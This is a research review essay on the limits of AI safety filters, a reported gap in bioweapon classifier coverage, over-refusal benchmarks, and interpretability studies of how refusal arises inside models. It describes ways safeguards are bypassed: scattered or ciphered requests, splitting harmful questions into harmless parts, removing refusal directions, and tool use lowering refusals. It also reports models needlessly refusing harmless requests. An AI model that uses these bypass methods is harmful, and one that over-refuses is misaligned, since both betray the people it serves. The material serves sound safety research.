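- **The filter works from outside.** Its developers can send prompts to the model and study the answers, but the filter in use has no full access to the model's weights and internal workings.
- **The filter lets innocent prompts through.** There are a great many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them. Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
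- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computing to open. Cryptographers have had candidates since 1996, whose security rests on unproven but widely studied assumptions.

Let G be any source of innocent prompts that meets these conditions. The theorem is that there exist a second source G′, which takes about as long to run as G, and a model M′ such that

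- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful answers, and
- no filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.

Ball and colleagues prove that some model has this weakness, but not that Claude, GPT or any other model in use has it. They admit that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way, but reply that flaws which looked artificial in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 attack that exploited a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

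The attacks that Cunningham and colleagues describe give some practical support to this reply. When attackers scattered a request through a long text, the input classifier failed to recognise the pieces, but the model behind it could put them together. This is not an instance of the theorem, because a better classifier could in principle learn to spot the pieces.

A similar theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. But the proof depends on a measure of harm designed for the purpose, which neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise in an answer, an output filter is easy to build. They have in mind answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan with an inconspicuous recommendation to exclude certain customers. Detailed instructions for making a weapon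 are usually easier to recognise, at least when the model writes them in plain language.

Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, and that safety therefore has to come from inside the model. This conclusion is stronger than the theorems support, because they rule out only a guarantee that would hold for every possible model. A filter without a guarantee can still stop most attackers, and the red-teaming results suggest that good filters do.

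The theorem on prompts also does not rule out probes, because it assumes a filter that cannot access the model's internals, and a probe can. This matters most in a two-stage system, where an exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage is a small classifier, the system can catch only what that small model recognises, whereas a probe can use the large model's computation. Nobody has proved that this is enough to catch every harmful exchange, and a probe can miss harm that the activations represent in a form it has not learned.

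### Traffic that no filter checks

Even a perfect filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. In the 2025 red-teaming, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a fault in the surrounding software. After the output classifier had flagged an answer, the system could go on sending up to 128 more tokens, so the user received harmful text even though the classifier had worked correctly.

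Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a much larger gap. In May 2025, Anthropic had begun running classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback on them. The gap lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

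The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer, so nobody was likely to notice the problem from the usual records. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could keep out someone who wanted such weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

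Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. According to Constantin, Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. These numbers are fairly reassuring, but a check of what people wrote may miss disguised requests, just as an input classifier can, because they can look harmless to a reader who doesn't see the answer.

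In the formula H = C × P × A, P was 1 for all of those exchanges, at least for biological weapons. Any safety had to come from the models' limits, their own refusals or the contractors' good intentions. The red-teaming results for the classifiers did not apply to these exchanges.

Anthropic's main concern is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would expect that they had gone around them rather than through them. He also describes a smaller incident from the same document, in which a few contractors obtained an access key for Claude Mythos Preview and could talk to the model without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. In the part on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also changed its risk rating for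 February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic gives certain users access to models whose output these classifiers do not restrict. Staff first check by hand that the organisation is legitimate, follows the company's policies and keeps its information secure. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that the classifiers would block for other users. An attacker who took over one of these accounts would not have to get past the classifiers.

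## Safety that comes from understanding the request

A single refusal can't establish that a model recognised the harm in a request, since a model that reacts to one alarming word may write the same reply as a model that has grasped the whole request. A working definition of safety from understanding therefore has to compare the model's responses to several related requests. A refusal comes from understanding if it meets two conditions:

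1. *It persists when the wording changes and the meaning does not.* A model that won't explain how to poison a colleague also declines if the user asks in other words or in another language.
2. *It disappears when a small change makes the request harmless.* The same model will explain how to poison the rats in a cellar.

Both conditions are matters of degree, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. They apply to the model with its filters off, because a good classifier could also meet them.

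The definition rules out a system that declines only the exact sentences on a long list. Such a system would answer harmless variants of those sentences, but it would also answer harmful ones as soon as the user changed a word. A list of every possible wording of every harmful request would meet the definition, but nobody could write one. A system that declines any text containing "kill" fails both conditions, for the same reasons as a word-list filter.

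Recognising harm makes a system safe only if it leads the model to decline. Suppose a model correctly labels a request as harmful whenever someone asks, then helps with it anyway. This model fully understands the request, but there is no refusal for the conditions to apply to.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test devoted to it. It contains 250 harmless questions that use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, such as how to kill a Python process, which is a running computer program. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts made with small edits, such as replacing the process with a person. A model that refuses everything or answers everything will do badly on one of the two sets.

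Models from 2023 made both mistakes. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the harmless questions but answered most of the harmful ones. GPT-4 did best. It fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and gave only one harmful answer.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the errors to lexical overfitting, meaning the models had learned to link certain words to refusal regardless of context. Llama 2 refused 24 of 25 questions that placed violence or crime in a safe setting, such as a video game. It often mentioned the game in its reply and still declined, so recognising that a request is harmless does not guarantee that a model will help.

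XSTest is now close to useless for comparing leading models. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six current models on it and on newer collections of harmless requests that are harder to tell from harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of requests each model itself refused. StrongREJECT, in the last column, consists of harmful requests.

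| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

The low scores on XSTest are real progress, but Röttger and colleagues warned from the start that their test can reveal weaknesses but can't prove general strength. Developers have also had three years to train on the published questions. On the newer collections, every model still refuses many requests that count as harmless.

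The figures for Opus 5 leave out its filter, which stopped another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests and 16.3% of the StrongREJECT ones. Across all 7,664 requests in Jordan's screening, the filter stopped 794 and the model refused 790, so the filter accounted for about half of the refusals.

A low refusal rate also doesn't prove good judgement. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents the same protein-design task three times, with a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a germ or toxin under the strictest controls. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, so it must have refused more than 80% of the harmless third. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh of 19 models by overall refusals but distinguished the risk levels best, refusing the riskiest prompts 79 percentage points more often than the harmless ones.

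It isn't clear that a model should refuse those riskiest prompts, because they still have a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might become a treatment for poisoning. The benchmark therefore measures how strongly refusals respond to a dangerous subject, which is only part of recognising harm. The refusals recorded for Anthropic's models may not come from the models themselves. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of those refusals cited the same general safety policy, and they suspect that the service around the model sent a small set of stock replies.

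### Trigger words or meaning

Over-refusal tests mostly check whether a model stops refusing when the harm is removed from a request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested whether refusals change when the harm stays the same, by changing single words in prompts to eight open-weight models. When they added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful requests that all the models had answered, refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

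This result is less damning than it looks, because in a related test on harmless prompts, nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. A person asked for a cake recipe in a message ending in "bomb" might also wonder what the sender wanted.

Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models had refused and replaced one alarming word in each with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. A similar replacement in harmful prompts lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, so these refusals had also depended partly on a word that the request didn't need.

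Even here, wording and meaning are hard to separate. About a quarter of the harmful prompts had no milder word with the same meaning. For the others, language models, not people, judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. The answers to the reworded harmful prompts were also only slightly more harmful on average, so fairly safe replies may have replaced some of the refusals. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the leading commercial models.

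Jordan's results suggest that current commercial models respond to what a user is asking for, not only to the topic. He collected requests for instructions, code or other usable material that a model refused on some tries and answered on others, and rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions on every try, whereas he would have expected about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference, so the topic alone had not caused the refusals. However, these were borderline requests, and the rewriting may have removed some trigger words along with the demand for instructions.

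Models probably learn to link words with refusal during training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. If training pairs this request with a refusal, the model may learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of the sentence too, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video".

To test this, the researchers removed the harmful part from each request in a set of training examples and kept the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused fewer than 4% of these harmless remainders. After the model was fine-tuned on the original requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary harmless examples, it refused 71% of them. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the remainders to be less like the training examples.

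Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless ones derived from the harmful examples. The model's refusal rate on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. It still refused 59% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, and attacks in one test succeeded 8% of the time, up from 1.4%. Teaching the model where to stop refusing therefore prevented many needless refusals, but it made the model somewhat less safe and did not teach it to recognize harm reliably.

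### Teaching the reasons for a refusal

Another approach is to teach a model why it should refuse. A typical refusal in training data starts with a stock apology, then explains the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the same models on 256 such refusals with different parts removed. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on complete refusals and 71% after training on the explanations alone. When the explanations named the specific harm, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", the figure rose to 80%.

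Safety stayed about the same. The model trained on explanations alone complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful test set and 6% in another, while the model trained on complete refusals complied with 2% in both. Kim and Kim conclude that stock apologies encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. The same apology fits any harmful request, so learning to produce it requires little attention to what is wrong with a particular one.

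OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more thorough version of this idea, in which a model learns the text of a written safety policy and reasons about it before answering. The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each of many requests, a model receives the relevant part of the policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples.
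3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The model has to learn the policy's content to produce the same reasoning without seeing it.
4. In further training, a model with access to the policy scores new answers, and the trained model learns to use its reasoning better.

Earlier methods used a written policy only to label or grade examples, and the model had to infer the rules from those labels or grades. A model that has learned the rule itself can apply it to a request in an unfamiliar form. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sent o1 an encoded request for a way to make payments that the police could not trace. The model decoded it, compared it with the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refused. A model trained only to imitate examples might have failed unless its training data had included encoded requests.

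OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering XSTest's harmless questions. Refusing more often would improve the first result but worsen the second, so that alone would not explain both gains. But o1 is also better at reasoning in general, and *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models usually follow written rules better than other models do. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better reasoning rather than from learning the policy.

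*PolicyAlign* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using three open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training directly from a policy caused less over-refusal on XSTest than existing safety training methods. It also gave all three models the lowest attack success rates on a difficult set of jailbreaks, with reductions of up to 45.6% from the original model.

A model that learns to reason about a policy can retain some of its earlier behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on the policy reasoning of other, mostly larger models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer to the original model's behaviour, as measured by the models' internal activations. Attack success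 fell by about 28% to 35% on average when they chose the answer least like the original model's behaviour.

These small models did not meet the definition, since their refusals did not always persist even when the wording stayed the same. OpenAI's much larger models may be more consistent, but a well-reasoned refusal from any model shows only that it could apply the policy on that occasion.

### The content of a request and the intent behind it

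The content of a request is what the user asks for, and the intent is what the user plans to do with the answer. A model receives only text, so it can judge the content directly but has to guess the intent.

Beneficial research in biology often involves dangerous materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, for which scientists have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same question, and a model couldn't tell from the question alone which of them had written it, however well it understood what was being asked.

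Users can explain who they are and why they are asking, but a dishonest user can copy an honest explanation. Models may also give such explanations little weight. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the stated purpose was to benefit others or the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 75% of the unselfish versions and 76% of the self-serving ones.

Training a model to guess intent can make it sensitive to tone instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it was worded more bluntly. This is only one example, but the wording changed o3's response even though o3 had learned to reason over a written policy.

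### Judging the answer instead of the user

Yuan and colleagues' solution, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to train the model to judge whether its answer would be harmful. They call the method safe-completions. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without working details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests safe alternatives. Further training then rewards each answer according to

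reward = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. Detailed instructions for a weapon may be very helpful to the person who asked, but with s = 0 they earn nothing. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because h is low. Helpfulness also includes useful warnings and alternatives, so a model can still earn a good reward when it has to withhold what the user asked for.

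OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not details that would make a theft materially easier. The user's stated intent still matters. The model should refuse even a general question from someone who announces a plan to blow up a building.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Between the experimental models, safety improved when intent was unclear and stayed about the same otherwise. The experimental pair is better evidence for the method because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

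Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, where the experimental model gained more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. But human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new approach. They rated 90% of the experimental model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained the old way. They found the experimental model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's more helpful in 30%.

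The remaining mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the experimental model was as safe as its counterpart and more helpful.

For a model trained this way, the two conditions have to apply to the dangerous details in an answer, not to whether the model refuses. A good model withholds those details however the user phrases the question, and provides them when a change in the request makes them harmless. It may do both without ever writing that it can't help.

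An attacker can get around a model that judges each answer separately by breaking a harmful question into ordinary technical ones, each with a safe answer, and combining the answers afterwards. If the model refuses all such questions, it also fails students and scientists.

### Checking identity instead of guessing intent

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes replacing guesses about users' intent with verified facts about them. A developer would define categories of risky knowledge, such as advanced virology, and train a classifier to recognise them in the model's answers. If an answer fell into one of these categories, the system would check whether the user had the required credentials. Everyday questions would need no verification, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from any user.

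Wybitul suggests starting with only two levels. For advanced biology, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity, users would need an email address from a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. An outside company could do the checks. An unverified attacker could then no longer collect specialised answers one question at a time, although questions that looked too ordinary to be classed as risky would still get through.

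Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. Each risky field would have a small module, like those in GRAM, and the system would check the user's credentials whenever the model activated that module. This would avoid relying on a separate classifier that understands less than the model does, but he did not test the idea. In both versions, something outside the answering model decides whether to block, so by the test of the gate both are safety from filters.

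Anthropic has moved towards this approach for biology. When it launched Claude Fable 5, classifiers sent almost all biology questions to the less capable Opus 5. In August 2026, the company rewrote the classifiers' rules to allow more harmless uses, which reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because even a better reading of the text cannot establish who is asking. A separate verification programme gives life scientists access to some other Claude models with looser restrictions.

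Wybitul acknowledges that users would lose some privacy and that access would be unequal. An independent researcher might have a good reason to ask about a virus but no institution to vouch for them. Classifier errors would also force people with harmless questions to prove who they are, and a company might hesitate to require this unless its competitors did the same. Even a correct check confirms only that someone belongs to an institution, not what they intend to do with the answer.

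## How recognising harm leads to refusal inside a model

The two conditions for safety from understanding can be checked by comparing a model's responses. Researchers who have the model's weights can also look at what happens inside it between reading a request and declining it. Their results suggest that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, and that a model does not always refuse when it recognises harm.

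### Reading activations and changing them

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of activations. Researchers treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for harmful requests lie, on average, to one side of the points for harmless ones, an arrow between the two averages gives a direction that may represent harm. The calculation is a difference of means:

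r = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests,

where h(x) is the list of activations for request x at a chosen layer and token. To read a new request, a researcher measures how far its activations extend along r. The result is a single score, like the one a probe gives.

A high score shows only a correlation. The harmful requests in the sample may also be shorter, or begin more often with "how to", in which case r will partly measure those differences. Even if r tracks harm, the model may not use r when it refuses.

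To test whether r causes refusal, researchers change the activations while the model runs and leave everything else the same. They can add r to the activations of a harmless request, or remove the component along r from the activations of a harmful one. If adding r makes the model refuse and removing it makes the model comply, r affects refusal. Adding a large amount can push a model into a state that no real request would produce, so removal is usually better evidence of how the model normally works.

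### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Later research, described in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, found whole families of directions that could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds and finds a different direction for each. The directions for refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble those for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Refusing because a request is unsafe therefore differs inside a model,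 as well as in wording, from refusing because the model is unable to help. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, increasing both refusals overall and over-refusal. This is probably because all 11 kinds share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each.

This evidence doesn't establish what a refusal direction represents. Arditi and colleagues compared chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect the harm in the request, the decision to refuse, or both.

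### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognising harm from refusing by studying two kinds of mistake that models make, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that chat software adds.

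At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were close to those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, they were close to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations at the first position thus reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the second reflected whether the model would refuse.

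To test for cause, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so it had to use a word that sounds like agreement to say that a request was harmful. When the researchers shifted the model's representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly", but it generally stayed "No" when they used the refusal direction instead.

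The first result is strong evidence, because the push produced a word that models rarely use to refuse. The second is weaker, because a push towards refusal would favour "No" whatever the model's assessment of harm, so it could have hidden a change in that assessment.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal in the model Qwen2 to detect jailbreaks based on persuasion. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

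Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a model's harm signal drives its refusal signal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. People can often tell what a single feature responds to, which is rarely possible with a single activation. The researchers looked for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harm. They interpreted features that appeared in every category as representing refusal, and features that appeared in only some as representing particular harms.

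Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Recognising harm therefore seems to help cause refusal in these models.

Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests that the models answered with plain versions that they refused. In Llama, the disguise lowered activity in the refusal features by 40% and in the harm features by 10%. In Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%. The disguises mostly left recognition of harm intact in Llama but weakened it considerably in Gemma. The study's method of sorting features is a weakness, because a general concept of harm would also appear in every category and so be counted as refusal.

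The earlier formula for harm, H = C × P × A, treats the model's willingness as a single factor, A. For a model that declines only when it recognises harm, A has two parts. Let R be 1 if the model recognises the harm and L be 1 if recognition leads to refusal. Then

A = 1 − R × L,

so the model goes along with the request if either part fails.

### Harm that a model recognises too late

An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the heads that connect recognition to refusal in nine models from six developers, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. He studied both safety refusals and political censorship, which works in a similar way. He paired each sensitive prompt with a matched control, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall in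 the same year.

The main test had three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of each head.
2. Run the sensitive prompt again with one head's output from the control prompt. If the push towards refusal weakens, the head is necessary for part of it.
3. Do the reverse. If the push grows stronger on the control prompt, the head is enough to produce some of it.

In every model, one head stood out as the best candidate, which Frank calls the gate head. Replacing its output weakened the push towards refusal by only 1% to 8.4%. In three models he also switched the gate head off, and most of the later heads that amplify the push then contributed less, by up to 26% in Qwen3-8B. The gate head seems to trigger refusal, while other parts of the model produce most of the push towards it. Frank did not show that a model without the gate head would stop refusing, so it isn't a gate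 in the formula's sense.

He then sent three of the models harmful or politically sensitive requests in a simple cipher. All three treated the text as a puzzle instead of refusing. In Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the gate head's contribution fell by 78%. The head is in layer 13, where the encoded requests looked no different from harmless ones. A sign of the harmful content appeared only in layers 24 to 29, too late to affect the gate head, because a model computes its layers in order.

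Frank tested this explanation by taking the gate head's output from the plain-text version of a request and inserting it while Phi-4-mini processed the encoded version. This restored refusal in six of eight cases. It restored none in Qwen3-8B, where refusal seems to involve more heads. Qwen3-8B also lacked the late sign of harm, since encoded political requests scored below harmless ones even in the deepest layer. The evidence for late recognition therefore comes mainly from one small model and one kind of cipher.

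Larger models may avoid the problem, as GPT-5.2 did when it refused Failure First's encoded requests. If a model writes out the decoded text before answering, it processes that text from the first layer, like any other plain text. But Frank's models also started to decode without refusing, so writing the text out is not always enough.

### The same harmful request with tools available

A tool is a function, such as sending an email or changing a file, that a model can call by writing a structured command. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks with and without tools. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a published test of harmful requests to AI agents. There were five conditions:

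- **Conversation:** the model had no tools and had to answer in text.
- **Agent instructions:** the instructions encouraged the model to use tools, but it had none.
- **Tools visible:** the model could see the tools, but had to answer in ordinary prose.
- **Tools visible, mixed instructions:** the same, except that the general instructions still said to call tools.
- **Tool use:** the model could see the tools and had to carry out the task with them.

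The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each model refused.

| Model | Conversation | Agent instructions | Tools visible | Tools visible, mixed instructions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
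| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Every model refused less often with tools than in conversation, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent instructions alone changed little. Giving the model the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, even when it was supposed to reply in prose. Testing in conversation would also be a poor way to rank these models, since Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-31B in conversation but less than half as often with tools.

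The models still recognised the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues calculated a harm direction from the conversations and used it to score the requests with tools. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. For the conversations themselves, the range was 81% to 95%. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests slightly less well when tools were involved, but this drop was small compared with the fall in refusals.

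The larger change was in how much harm it took to trigger a refusal. In conversation, most models refused almost any request with a harmful purpose, even if its harm score was fairly low. With tools, they mostly complied until the score was much higher. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 points. In the formula, R stayed close to 1 while L often became 0.

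The two settings also seem to rely on partly different neurons. In all seven models with a standard design, switching off the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting weakened the signal more in that setting than in the other. The eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, sends each token through only some of its parts, which makes such tests harder. Refusals with tools were also more fragile. In all seven models, an automated search for text that undoes a refusal succeeded more often with tools than in conversation, and for Llama-3.1-70B it always succeeded with tools and never in conversation.

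The researchers used a language model to count refusals in the conversations, but in the conditions with tools they used a program that checked for harmful tool calls. That program would presumably have missed harmful help written in prose, so the true drop in refusals may be larger than the measured one. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons before it acts might refuse more. They do not know which stage of training causes the difference.

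Tools are one change in format that makes models refuse less. Another is requiring them to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, as the title of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) indicates.

### Whether a probe reads harm or wording

The claim that harm stays readable depends on what a direction or probe detects. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that many probes learn superficial patterns. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests. A simple program that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original collections, so high accuracy there did not require an understanding of harm.

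The researchers then made harmful requests harmless but kept the sentence structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes still labelled most of them harmful. When the researchers also rephrased these harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the errors came from the sentence structure. Alarming words also caused errors, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions as harmful.

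Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the models themselves fail to understand harm. The same models were right at least 96% of the time when asked directly whether a request was safe. But this test used the original collections, where counting words is also a good way to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It would have been more convincing with the harmless requests that fooled the probes.

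A model's own behaviour can also depend on single words. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) changed requests for a good film, made in the context of a child, into requests for an "explicit" or "naughty" one. Copying activations between the two versions suggested that the word itself, represented in early layers, could trigger safety behaviour. These words also change the meaning of the request, though, so the model may be responding partly to that meaning.

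The best answer to this objection is to control for wording during training and testing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect hidden instructions in text an agent reads. For many of the attacks in the training data, the researchers added a matching example with the same text and position but no attack. False alarms on such examples fell from 59% to 17%, but the new classifier missed more of the plain attacks in applications it had not been trained on.

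Frank addressed the same problem. His probes separated sensitive political prompts from control prompts perfectly, but they could also learn arbitrary labels perfectly, so accuracy alone proved nothing. He then trained the probes on all but one political topic and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 100%, while probes for arbitrary labels did no better than chance. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise tested each request with a direction calculated without that request, and found that a direction from one setting also worked in the other.

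These controls make it unlikely that the harm readings come from wording alone, but they can't rule out every shared pattern. Experiments that change activations provide a different kind of evidence. Pushing activations along Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction changed a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm, which would be hard to explain if the direction represented only a way of phrasing requests.

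### Removing the ability to write harmful text

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, avoided the problem of interpreting probes by changing a model's weights and watching what it could still do. They first gave each weight w a score,

score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is high when the model assigns a low probability to a harmful answer. (L here has nothing to do with the link to refusal.) A negative score means that setting w to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers did this to the weights with the strongest effect, but spared those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

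Researchers sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, by removing only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities, although they followed instructions less well. When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Weights chosen for their part in writing malware also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on hurting people, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same weights.

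The models could still detect harmful requests, explain why they were harmful, and refuse them. Removing the weights behind refusal had the opposite effect: the models could write harmful text but refused much less. Each ability could fail while the other remained, which is good evidence that they depend on different parts of the model.

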